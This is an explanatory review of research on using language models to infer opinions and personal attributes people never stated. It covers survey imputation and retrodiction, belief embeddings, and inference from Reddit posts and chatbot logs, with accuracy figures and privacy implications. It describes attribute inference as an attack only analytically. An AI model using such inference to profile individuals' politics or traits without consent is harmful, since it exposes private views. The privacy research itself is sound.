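# Inferring opinions people never stated: language models, survey answers and privacy

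## What counts as an opinion nobody asked about

Opinion inference means predicting what a person thinks from other information about them, such as their answers to other questions, forum posts or conversations with a chatbot. Survey researchers have studied a modest form of it since the 1970s to fill gaps in questionnaires. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have extended it to questions that have never appeared in a survey and to people who have never taken one. This makes opinion inference a privacy problem as well as a routine tool of survey research.

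Suppose a respondent in a national survey has answered fifty questions, on topics such as religion, abortion, taxes and party, but not the one about same-sex marriage. A model uses her answers and the wording of the missing question to estimate an 80 per cent chance that she would agree. How far we can rely on that estimate depends a good deal on why her answer is missing.

### Four ways for an answer to be missing

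A survey respondent may have no recorded answer on same-sex marriage because she skipped the question, refused to answer it, or wasn't asked because the survey's designers put it to only half the sample to save time. Other people did answer it that year, so a statistician can estimate her answer from the replies of respondents with similar views, a method called imputation. This works less well for refusals than for accidental skips. If opponents of same-sex marriage decline the question more often than supporters do, perhaps because they expect disapproval, the people who answered don't represent those who didn't. Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random".

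The questionnaire may also have left out same-sex marriage in the year of the interview. Nobody's answer from that year exists, but a model can estimate the missing answers from those given in earlier or later years. Kim and Lee (2023) call this retrodiction in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, for which they built such a model on the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. These gaps are common because an interview has room for only so many questions, and designers tend to add a new one after the issue has caught the public's attention, which leaves the early part of the change unrecorded.

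A harder task is predicting answers to a question when the model's training data contain no one's answers to it from any year. Kim and Lee call this unasked opinion prediction. A conventional statistical method represents a question only by the answers people gave, so it has no data to use here, but a language model can use the question's wording. Kim and Lee suggest that researchers could use such predictions to study views on sensitive issues without asking about them directly. That appeals to survey researchers, but it may be exactly what the people whose views are predicted object to.

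Outside surveys, there is usually no questionnaire. Someone writes about films, religion or the drive to work, and someone else gives the text to a model and asks which party the writer favours. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with posts from Reddit and the debating site Debate.org in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. Deducing a person's undisclosed facts or attitudes from other information about them is called attribute inference. Unlike a survey respondent, the writer of a forum post has not agreed to an interview and has no chance to decline a question.

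### Language models, hidden states and embeddings

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". For a longer continuation the probabilities multiply, so that the chance of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ after a prompt p is

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × P(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂).

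A researcher can predict the missing survey answer by putting the respondent's fifty answers in a prompt, adding the question about same-sex marriage, and comparing the model's probabilities for "agree" and "disagree" as the next token.

As a language model turns input text into output probabilities, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are called hidden states. The hidden state at the last token of a question depends on the whole question, so it can serve as a numerical summary of what the question is about. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, a question or a person, arranged so that similar things lie close together. A question about adoption by gay couples should lie near one about same-sex marriage and far from one about road building. Hidden states can supply embeddings of questions, as they do in Kim and Lee's model. People can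 have embeddings too, with respondents who answer alike placed close together.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose eight people in a group of ten support same-sex marriage and two oppose it. The base rate of support, or the share of the group that holds the opinion, is 80 per cent. A program that outputs "support" for everyone is right eight times out of ten without using information about any individual. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested methods for inferring people's gender, race or ethnicity in two large data sets. In three of the four tests, three of the methods did worse than simply guessing the most common value for everyone.

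A model might rank the ten people from most to least likely to support, with supporters in the top five places, an opponent sixth, three more supporters next and the other opponent last. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen supporter ranks above a randomly chosen opponent. Eight supporters and two opponents make sixteen pairs. Five supporters rank above the first opponent and all eight rank above the second, so thirteen of the sixteen pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

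AUC needs only a ranking, whereas macro F1 needs a verdict on each person. Say the model labels the bottom two as opponents, which catches one real opponent and mislabels one supporter. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of people under a label who belong there) with recall (the share of the class that the label reaches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the opponents, precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. For the supporters, both are 7/8, so F1 is 0.875. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.69.

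| | Share correct | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Support" for everyone | 80% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| The model | 80% | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The two have the same simple accuracy, but only the model distinguishes between individuals. Random guessing between two classes of equal size has an expected macro F1 of 0.5, which Lee and colleagues use as their baseline.

### Why opinions are predictable at all

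Opinions correlate with one another and with tastes and group memberships. Lee and colleagues list several reasons. People befriend others like themselves, move to places where such people live, and learn from their peers which beliefs and habits go together. Some pairings may have begun by chance and then spread. A taste for pickup trucks can be evidence of someone's view on taxation even if it doesn't cause that view.

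In its simplest form, the prediction is a conditional probability. Jayaraman and Evans define imputation as choosing the value t that maximises Pr(t | what is known about the person). Suppose that 70 per cent of a population supports same-sex marriage, but only 20 per cent of the people who share a respondent's answers on religion, abortion and party support it. The best guess is then that she opposes it, even though most of the population supports it, and that guess will be wrong for one in five of the people who share her answers.

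Studies of American voters in the 1950s found only low to moderate associations between positions on related issues, as Smith recounts in *Nonattitudes* (1981), a review of research on people who answer survey questions without holding a view. The associations were stronger among the educated and the politically active. Predictions of these people's opinions are probably better too, though not necessarily.

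The study that made this kind of inference widely known did not use a language model. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) fitted a regression to the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the regression could tell which was which 85 per cent of the time. This figure is an AUC, so it does not measure accuracy on users judged one at a time. Few of the useful Likes were obvious signs of the trait being predicted. Under 5 per cent of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and the predictions relied on popular, weakly informative Likes such as Britney Spears.

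That method needed a large collection of people whose Likes and traits the researchers already had. Language models removed that requirement. Lee and colleagues argue that training on text from across the web leaves the correlations between culture and politics inside the model, so a plain prompt can do what once took a purpose-built data set. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found that off-the-shelf models could infer personal attributes from Reddit profiles at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in a 240th of the time. Those attributes were facts such as location, income and sex, not opinions. Purpose-built data are still useful, since Kim and Lee train part of their system on survey answers.

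### Memorisation, membership and identity

Little research on privacy in machine learning concerns what models can infer about people. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers from leading conferences and found that 48.4 per cent dealt with models leaking stored training data, while 5.8 per cent dealt with models inferring attributes from innocuous material.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model cannot have memorised text that was absent from its training data. Even word-for-word output does not prove memorisation. Using an automated search for prompts, they got Llama 2, a model from 2023, to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, which could not have been in its training data. They therefore count a passage as memorised only if the model gives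 it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data.

Inference isn't limited to people whose writing is in the training data, because a model can work from whatever text someone supplies. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a Reddit user complains of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the user in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. GPT-4 could infer this from a general fact about Melbourne traffic without any record of the user, so removing the user's own posts from the training data would not have prevented it.

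Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. NIST also defines attribute inference more narrowly than most writers on language models do. Under NIST's definition, the attacker already has part of a training record and uses the trained model to extract the sensitive rest.

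Jayaraman and Evans tested whether attacks of that narrower kind reveal anything that ordinary imputation would not. They had each method pick the 100 patients in a Texas data set most likely to be Hispanic. When the attacker had 5,000 records of its own, imputation was correct for about 62 per cent of its picks, and the best attack with full access to the model's internals for about 64 per cent. With only 50 records, imputation was correct for 24 per cent and the attack for 50 per cent. The model helped most when the attacker knew little about the population, which suggests that much of what leaked was general information about that population.

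Re-identification means finding out who an anonymous person is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as building a profile of an anonymous author from their posts, then matching the profile to a known identity. Attribute inference can supply the profile, but it doesn't require a match. For example, an employer might infer the politics of a candidate whose name is on the application, and a website might infer the politics of a visitor it never identifies.

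### Opinions that may not exist yet

Unlike the Melbourne commuter's home address, an opinion may not exist until someone asks about it. It can also be half-formed, or change from one interview to the next.

The political scientist Philip Converse, whose work Smith reviews, compared what the same Americans told interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and answers four years apart correlated about as well. If people had really been changing their minds, the correlation should have been lower after four years than after two. Converse concluded that many respondents had no view and chose more or less at random. Others reanalysed the same interviews and argued that the attitudes were real and stable but the questions measured them badly. Smith thought both sides separated attitudes from nonattitudes too sharply, and that the difference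 is a matter of degree.

In a 1978 experiment, interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they did not know rose from 4.7 per cent to 22.4 per cent when the question offered "don't know" as an option. It seems that roughly one person in six will state a position only if "don't know" is not offered.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, dropped the assumption that most people have ready-made opinions. They argued that a person holds a mixture of conflicting considerations and answers from whichever come to mind, so a small change in wording can shift the result. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) agrees that people construct their answers but objects to treating them as answer-producing machines. It describes a survey as a conversation in which respondents use the few words they are allowed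 for their own purposes.

Prediction is still possible despite all this, because its target is an answer, and we can check an answer by asking. But a correct prediction may not reveal an opinion the person already held. If our respondent had never thought about same-sex marriage, a correct "agree" forecasts what she would say if asked and uncovers nothing she was keeping to herself, which makes it harder to call the guess a breach of privacy. Kim and Lee's scoring can also hide this difference, because it reduces each reply to agree or disagree and so counts a firm conviction the same as a faint leaning.

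## Predicting unasked survey answers from other answers

The General Social Survey has asked thousands of questions, but each respondent has answered only a small part of them. Kim and Lee used data from 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions in the 33 rounds between 1972 and 2021. A table with a row for each person and a column for each question would have about 255 million cells, but only about 14.5 million would contain an answer, or roughly 210 per person. The model estimates the missing answers.

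The researchers first had to put every question into yes-or-no form. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sorted the questions by type and divided each set of response options into yes and no, and the researchers then checked and corrected its labels. Of the questions, 68 per cent concern attitudes, 27 per cent concern behaviour, such as how often someone refuses meat for moral or environmental reasons, and 5 per cent concern facts, so the accuracy figures below aren't purely about opinions. Middle answers count as no, so someone who neither agrees nor disagrees with same-sex marriage is grouped with its opponents. Kim and Lee call the two-way split a favourable case for their method.

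### How the model reaches a probability

Suppose we want to know whether a woman interviewed in 1994 would have agreed that same-sex couples have the right to marry. The survey used this wording only between 2006 and 2018. The model represents the question, the woman and the year each as a list of 50 numbers.

The question's list comes from Alpaca-7B, an open language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. Kim and Lee feed it the question and take the hidden state at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers. A small trainable layer compresses these to 50. Alpaca's own parameters stay frozen during training, and the model receives only the question, with no information about the woman.

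Her list begins as 50 random numbers. During training the model predicts the answers she did give, and each error shifts her numbers slightly, so that people who answer alike end up with similar lists. The model learns the year's list the same way. Adding age, race, income and other demographic facts made little difference, so Kim and Lee left them out but kept party and political ideology.

The three lists, joined end to end, make one list of 150 numbers called x₀. It then passes through three "cross layers", each of which applies the formula

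xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ.

Here xₗ is the list as it enters the layer. The layer forms weighted mixtures of its entries, using weights Wₗ and constants bₗ that the model has learned. It multiplies each mixture by the matching entry of the original list (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication) and adds the result to xₗ. The multiplication matters because, if the model could only add, being liberal would push the answer in the same direction and by the same amount for every question in every year.

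An invented example with three entries instead of 150 shows the effect. Let s = 1 mean that the question concerns gay rights, r = 0.5 that the woman is somewhat liberal, and t = −0.6 that the year is early. Suppose the first layer's weights multiply the year's entry by the woman's. That entry becomes (−0.6 × 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.9. If the second layer multiplies the question's entry by this result, it becomes (1 × −0.9) + 1 = 0.1. Written out, the new entry is

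s + s×t + s×r×t = 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1.

The last term combines the question, the person and the year, so the effect of being liberal on this question can change over time. In the real model, the entries are unlabeled, and three cross layers can multiply up to four of them together.

Three ordinary neural-network layers then reduce the 150 numbers to a single score z, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. A score of −1.4 would give the woman about a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. One training run takes about 12 hours on a single modest graphics processor and costs six or seven dollars. Other researchers have adopted the design. *Semantic Embedding and Synthetic Augmentation for Longitudinal Survey Prediction (Student Abstract)* (Rezvani, Hyk and colleagues, 2026) applies question embeddings and cross layers to 15 waves of vaccination surveys and reports a strong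 improvement in coping with questionnaires that changed over time.

### Three tests

Kim and Lee ran three tests that differed in which answers they hid from the model during training. For each test, they divided the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had hidden every part once.

Two comparison methods work from answers alone. Matrix factorisation, also used to recommend films, learns a list of numbers for each person and each question, then multiplies the two lists together to predict an answer. Chained regression (MICE), the standard tool of survey statisticians, predicts the answer to each question from the answers to others.

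| Test | What they hid | AUC, Kim and Lee's model | AUC, matrix factorisation | AUC, chained regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | A random tenth of all answers | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.780 |
| Retrodiction | All answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 | 0.807 | 0.727 |
| Unasked opinion prediction | All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | Not possible | Not possible |

The language model adds little in the first test. Matrix factorisation has nearly the same AUC and also gets 78 per cent of answers right. When other people answered the question in the same year, their answers already provide most of the information that the question's wording could add.

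That test hides answers at random, but refusals are often not random. When Kim and Lee also simulated non-random refusals, the AUC fell to 0.824. But they chose which answers to delete based on demographic facts the model had not seen, such as age and religion. The simulation therefore doesn't cover the case that matters most for privacy, in which someone declines to answer because her view is unpopular.

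The model pulls ahead in retrodiction, though by how much is unclear. Elsewhere, the same paper compares the model with versions of matrix factorisation that also use the question's text, and there it reports 0.829 for the model and 0.728 for plain matrix factorisation. The higher pair of figures seems to cover only questions that the survey asked in two or more years. About six in ten questions appear in only one year, and hiding that year leaves no answers, which turns retrodiction into unasked prediction. The model leads in both pairs. Adding text to matrix factorisation did not help, so the advantage must depend on how the model combines the text with the other information.

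The AUC of 0.701 for unasked questions is well above guessing and well below the other two results. An earlier version of the paper, with 3,110 questions, reported 0.73, and a later check on one of the ten parts gave 0.671. Replacing Alpaca with GPT-J, which is almost as large, lowered the AUC to 0.661, and using the much smaller RoBERTa-large lowered it to 0.573. Kim and Lee take this as a sign that larger models do better. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because there are only three models, and they also differ in design and training.

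Even 0.701 probably overstates how well the method predicts opinions on new topics. The researchers hid individual questions at random, so closely related questions often stayed in the training data. For example, the survey has two questions on same-sex marriage that differ by little more than the word "should", and hiding one while keeping people's answers to the other hardly tests the model on an unasked question. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they tested only questions related to ones the survey had asked, and that their results don't show how well the model would predict something like attitudes to K-pop.

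Language models may be able to connect more distant topics. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell collected answers to a deliberately varied set of statements and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could reproduce the correlations between pairs of attitudes. However, knowing how two attitudes correlate in a population isn't enough to know what one person thinks.

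### How much of the score is about the person

Kim and Lee calculate the AUC of 0.86 over all questions together, so many of the pairs it compares consist of one person's yes to one question and another person's no to a different question. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model could take two people who disagree about same-sex marriage and tell which one supports it 86 per cent of the time.

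Suppose 90 per cent of people answer yes to one survey question and 10 per cent answer yes to another. A program with no information about any individual gives everybody a 90 per cent chance of yes on the first question and a 10 per cent chance on the second. Its AUC is 0.5 on each question alone but 0.90 over both together, because most of the yes answers belong to the first question and most of the no answers to the second.

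An experiment by Kim and Lee gives an idea of the size of this effect. They randomly shuffled one kind of list in the trained retrodiction model and left the others in place. Shuffling the years lowered the AUC only from 0.857 to 0.849, while shuffling the questions lowered it to 0.509, about the level of guessing. When they shuffled the respondents, so that the model worked from a stranger's list, the AUC was still 0.720, slightly higher than the model achieved on unasked questions with the right person's list.

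Results for single questions are more informative and vary widely. The retrodiction AUC is 0.851 for the right of same-sex couples to marry, 0.941 for whether a woman who can't afford more children should be able to have an abortion, and 0.523 for trust in the news media. It is 0.797 for the statement "I consider myself pro-choice" but 0.388, worse than guessing, for "I consider myself pro-life." The two statements have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. Perhaps the model gave them similar lists and so predicted that people who agree with the first would also agree with the second.

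The model tends to predict answers better when a question correlates strongly with respondents' political ideology. The median AUC is about 0.79 among the forty questions with the strongest correlation and about 0.66 among the forty with the weakest. Across all the questions, however, the strength of this correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in AUC. The model does well on private prayer and on the roles of men and women in the home, which barely correlate with the liberal–conservative scale, presumably because answers within topics such as religion or family life correlate with one another.

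Questions with many missing answers are harder to predict. Missing answers include refusals, "don't know" and questions that didn't apply to the respondent, so we can't tell from this whether people are harder to predict on the subjects they most want to keep private. Questions that divide the population fairly evenly are also somewhat harder to predict than those on which nearly everyone agrees.

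### Estimates for whole populations

Pollsters usually want to know what share of the public holds a view. To estimate this share, Kim and Lee average the individual probabilities, giving more weight to people from groups under-represented in the sample, and then adjust the average for a known distortion near 0 and 100 per cent. Individual errors can cancel out in the average if some are too high and others too low.

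| Share of estimates within | Imputation | Retrodiction | Unasked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points of the survey result | 74.0% | 50.6% | 10.8% |
| 5 points | 91.9% | 73.6% | 17.5% |
| 10 points | 99.3% | 94.6% | 34.3% |

For unasked questions, the estimates have a respectable correlation of 0.68 with the true results. This shows only that the model tends to give higher estimates for more popular opinions. Two-thirds of the estimates miss by more than ten points, an error too large to be useful in an election poll.

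For retrodiction, the correlation is above 0.98, and it stays at 0.96 or higher when the nearest data are at least eight years away. A plain trend line fitted separately to each question does about as well overall, but the model does better on questions that the survey asked only once or twice, where there is little or no trend to fit.

These tests hide answers from years when the question was asked, but retrodiction is meant to fill in years when it wasn't. Kim and Lee therefore searched the Roper Center, an archive of American opinion polls, for matching questions in other organisations' surveys. The model's estimates for years when the General Social Survey hadn't asked the question differed from the outside polls by 12 points on average, while the survey's own results, in years when it had asked, differed by 11 points. The model was therefore nearly as close to the outside polls as a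 real survey was, but an 11-point gap between real surveys suggests that the questions often didn't match well. Gemini, which approved the matches, had instructions to check whether a yes to one question would generally imply a yes to the other, which is a looser standard than requiring both questions to ask the same thing.

On same-sex marriage, the model's estimates track the outside polls from 1992 onwards. The comparison includes no polls from the 1970s and 1980s, so it can't check the estimates for those decades. The estimates also depend on the question's wording. Adding "should", so that the question asks whether couples should have the right to marry, lowers the model's average predicted support from 37 to 28 per cent. The survey never used both versions in the same round, so we can't tell whether the change would have affected real respondents as much.

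A small number of real answers can repair an estimate that is off in this way. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use a method called prediction-powered inference. They take a large census file, which has people's demographic details but not their opinions, and predict an answer for everyone in it. They also predict the answers of people in an ordinary survey, where they can compare each prediction with what the person said. The corrected estimate is

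(average prediction in the census file) + (average of actual answer minus prediction in the survey).

If the predictions put support at 60 per cent, but support among the people surveyed is 8 points lower than predicted for them, the corrected estimate is 52 per cent. The correction works however biased the predictions are. Good predictions also make the estimate more precise, because the survey then only has to measure their errors. In the simplest case, if the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in answers, a survey of n people becomes as precise as a survey of n/(1 − R²) people without predictions. With an R² of 0.10, the gain in precision is the same as from interviewing about 11 per cent more people.

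Wei and Zhu tried this on 83 opinion and health questions. Predictors trained on survey answers improved the estimates as much as 7 to 12 per cent more interviews would have, and language models playing the part of respondents improved them less. By the simple formula, gains of that size mean that demographic details explained only around a tenth of the variation in answers. The correction needs some people's real answers, so it can't fix an estimate for a question that nobody has been asked.

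### Asking a chatbot instead

A much simpler approach is to describe the respondent to a general-purpose language model and ask it to predict her answer. Kim and Lee tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 2018 survey. One prompt gave 15 of the respondent's characteristics, including race, income, religion, political party and ideology. A second added her answers to ten random questions, and a third instead added her answers to the ten questions most strongly correlated with the one being predicted.

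| Method | Share correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, characteristics only | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o, with ten random answers | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, with the ten most correlated answers | 70.3% |
| Kim and Lee's model, unasked questions | 67.2% |
| Kim and Lee's model, retrodiction | 72.3% |
| Kim and Lee's model, imputation | 78.7% |

Gemini's figures are within two points of GPT-4o's. Kim and Lee conclude that their model beats prompting at imputation and retrodiction and does about as well on unasked questions.

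The comparison on unasked questions isn't quite fair to Kim and Lee's own model. Finding the ten answers that correlate most strongly with a question requires that many people have already answered it. Those correlations don't exist for a truly new question, so the fair comparison is with the first two prompts, where the trained model is two or three points ahead of GPT-4o. An attacker could instead choose the ten answers by topic, such as using answers about religion and abortion to predict a view on same-sex marriage. This would need no one's answers to the target question and might recover much of the gain, but they did not test it.

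In other ways the comparison favours the trained model. It learns from every answer a person gave, while the chatbots had ten at most. Both chatbots also date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Ten random answers added less than one percentage point to GPT-4o's performance with the characteristics alone, so a few answers have to be well chosen to help.

### Placing people in a space of beliefs

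The General Social Survey covers subjects that social scientists care about, while Debate.org users also argued and voted on lighter questions, such as whether Batman could beat Spiderman. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) used about 197,000 votes by 40,000 Debate.org users to build an embedding of beliefs.

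The researchers turned each vote into a sentence such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified" and started from S-BERT, a small language model that produces embeddings of sentences based only on their meaning. They retrained it on triplets consisting of a belief, a second belief that the same user held, and a third that conflicted with the first or tended to go with its opposite. Training moved the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third farther away. Afterwards, disbelief in God was close to support for abortion rights, although the sentences themselves have little in common.

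A person's position in this space is the average position of her known beliefs. To predict her vote in a new debate, the researchers place both "I agree" and "I disagree" in the space and choose whichever is closer to her position. They hid a fifth of the debates at a time, so the model had no votes on the debates it had to predict. Its macro F1 was 0.59, against 0.53 for S-BERT before retraining and 0.50 for random choice.

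That's a weak result on average, but the errors aren't spread evenly. Suppose that one answer lies 10 units from the person and the other 12. Lee and colleagues measure the difference relative to the shorter distance,

d* = (12 − 10)/10 = 0.2.

When d* is close to zero, people choose the nearer answer only about half the time. The share rises steadily with d*, and nearly everyone chooses the nearer answer when d* is about 1.5, as it is for distances of 10 and 25. Someone using the method could therefore ignore most of its guesses and act only on those with a high d*. An average score doesn't show which guesses are reliable, so it is a poor guide to how exposed a particular person is on a particular question.

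Prediction was better for users with longer voting records and for those whose known beliefs lay close together. Opinions on religion and philosophy were easier to predict than those on sports and games. Kim and Lee's model has to learn a new list of numbers for every new person, whereas this method should only need to average the positions of the person's stated beliefs. However, the researchers tested it only on users whose other votes were in the training data.

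### Demographics or other opinions

In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing who a person is or what else they think is more useful for predicting their view on a new question. They used Debate.org votes and nine open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which they did not train for the task. For each of 5,775 users with at least five recorded stances, they used the oldest 80 per cent of stances to predict the newest 20 per cent. They removed earlier stances that closely resembled the one they wanted to predict, since these could give the answer away.

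Each model made predictions with no information about the user, with the user's profile, with the earlier stances, and with both. The table gives the nine models' mean macro F1, multiplied by 100.

| Topic | No information | Profile | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
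| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Technology | 47.1 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |

Overall, the profile and the earlier stances were about equally useful, and using both added little. The best single model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 63.5 with both. Combining the nine models' answers by vote raised the score on religion to 72.1, the highest for any topic.

Malone and colleagues conclude that demographics matter more for beliefs tied to identity, such as politics and religion, while earlier stances matter more for personal taste. But they count the user's stated political and religious ideology as demographics. In their sample prompt, the profile describes a 23-year-old man as libertarian and agnostic, and the model has to predict whether he thinks that explaining the universe requires a God. Describing him as agnostic comes close to answering that question. So the results on religion and politics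 may show mainly that one stated belief helps predict another. They don't show that age, sex, education and income reveal much about a person's beliefs.

Kim and Lee's finding that demographic facts added almost nothing once the model had a person's answers supports the same conclusion. Hiding your age and income may therefore do little to protect your privacy if your other opinions are on record.

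Adding more stances to the prompt did not reliably help the models in this experiment, and performance mostly fell once a prompt contained more than 50. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' predictions, based on data from the same site, improved with longer records. Small language models probably make poor use of long lists, since the information is evidently there. The Debate.org scores are also hard to compare with those from the General Social Survey because they use a different measure and the site's users were not a representative sample of the public. Malone and colleagues add that nobody has tested how well people would do at the same task, so we don't know whether 57.8 is better or worse than a human guess.

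### Who is easier to predict

Some groups are more predictable than others. The figures below are from Kim and Lee's imputation test, with AUC calculated separately for each group.

| Less predictable | AUC | More predictable | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 0.853 | Graduate degree | 0.888 |
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 0.855 | Highest fifth of incomes | 0.881 |
| Black respondents | 0.854 | White respondents | 0.872 |
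| Independents | 0.860 | Strong Republicans | 0.876 |

Strong Democrats, at 0.868, are also ahead of independents. The gaps are small, but they appear in all three tests and remain when Kim and Lee compare people who are alike in the other respects.

Matrix factorisation, which uses no text, shows much the same gaps as the language model. Kim and Lee therefore think the cause is probably how people's opinions fit together, rather than the under-representation of Black Americans in the text that language models learn from. This is consistent with the 1950s research on educated and politically active voters. The small share of Black respondents in the survey, about 14 per cent in a typical year, may also contribute.

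Group AUCs have the same weakness as the overall figure, because a model can raise its score by predicting popular answers. If someone usually sides with the majority, a model can predict her answers well without any information about her. Some of the difference between groups could therefore arise because White, richer and better-educated respondents hold majority opinions more often.

Lee and colleagues found no significant differences by party, religion or gender in the belief space. This doesn't contradict the survey results, because their study compared Democrats with Republicans, whereas the larger gap in the survey is between people with a strong party attachment and people with none.

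The model predicts the opinions of strong partisans and graduates more accurately, which puts their privacy at greater risk. It more often attributes the wrong opinion to independents, poorer people and members of minorities. It also underestimates how much people within most demographic groups differ from one another.

### What an attacker would need

To use Kim and Lee's model against a particular person, an attacker would need that person's answers to many other questions, because the model can learn her list of 50 numbers only from those answers. The attacker would also need many other people's answers to the same questions, which are easier to get because the General Social Survey is public. Its public files carry no names, however, so an attacker who predicted an answer for one of its rows still wouldn't know whose row it was.

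Imputing missing survey answers accurately takes many other answers. Kim and Lee varied the number of questions in the training data, using respondents from 2016, 2018 and 2021. For questions that other people had answered, the imputation AUC was 0.83 with 50 questions and peaked at 0.88 with 200. For questions nobody had answered, the amount of training data made no consistent difference, so collecting more answers to other questions may not make up for having none to the target question.

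Few outsiders have 50 of a person's survey answers, but a polling company that interviews the same panel every month could easily have more. So could a research team that builds digital twins, which are language models that answer new questions in place of a real participant. Someone who declined a question about abortion has already given these organisations answers on religion, sex and the role of women, and the model predicts best from those answers.

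The attack is easier to mount with less information, but it is also less accurate. Anyone can paste a profile and a few known opinions into a chatbot, without training a model or needing survey data. In the experiments above, this gave the right answer on 64 to 70 per cent of survey questions, but many of those questions have a popular answer that would be a good guess for anybody. Kim and Lee advise against using predictions of unasked opinions for any high-stakes decision that could harm an individual.

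## Inferring opinions from ordinary writing

Few people have answered fifty survey questions, but many have written thousands of words on Reddit, on X or to ChatGPT. A model inferring an opinion from this text usually has to rely on remarks about something else. Researchers have tested how well this works, and their results depend heavily on how they determined what was true of each writer. Some read the posts and judged for themselves, some invented the writers, some looked at which forums the writers used, and some asked the writers directly.

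### Facts about Reddit users

The best-known test, from 2023, concerns facts rather than opinions. Staab and colleagues took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They read every profile and labelled whichever of eight attributes they could infer: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They kept the 1,066 of their 1,184 labels that they were at least "quite certain" about, and had nine language models guess the same attributes from the comments alone.

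GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the researchers' label 85.5 per cent of the time on its first guess and 95.2 per cent within three guesses. Its first-guess accuracy ranged from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex.

There is no good reason to expect the same accuracy for opinions. Someone who lives in Melbourne will eventually mention its traffic or weather, but may never write anything related to taxes, even if they want them lowered.

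The 85 per cent doesn't apply to Reddit users in general either. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, and the researchers could label only 28 per cent of them, or about two per person. GPT-4's score therefore covers only what a careful reader could infer, and about a quarter of the labels had the lowest difficulty rating. We don't know how often GPT-4 would have been right about the rest. The models were at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers could see which forum a comment came from and look things up online. The researchers needed the name of the forum (r/Houston, for example) for 51 labels, and GPT-4 still got many of these right from the text.

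Labels of this kind also hide any mistakes that the reader and the model share. If both guess that someone who writes about Linux is a man, the test counts the guess as correct even if the writer is a woman. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) checked guesses against independent records of gender. Zaman and Garimella collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people described themselves outright. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, guessed the gender of about three-quarters of the volunteers correctly. Guessing "man" every time would have been right for two-thirds. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, largely because they asked about technical subjects.

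That is far below GPT-4's 97.8 per cent accuracy in inferring Reddit users' sex. Some of the gap probably comes from the labels, but we can't say how much because the models, countries and texts also differ.

### Larger models and invented conversations

Larger models did better on the Reddit profiles. Llama 2 was right 51 per cent of the time with 7 billion parameters and 66 per cent with 70 billion. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size again with ten open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 525 synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues had published in place of the real profiles. Within a family of models, the larger one was usually more accurate. Size was a poor guide to accuracy across families. For example, Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, did better than Qwen3, with 14 billion.

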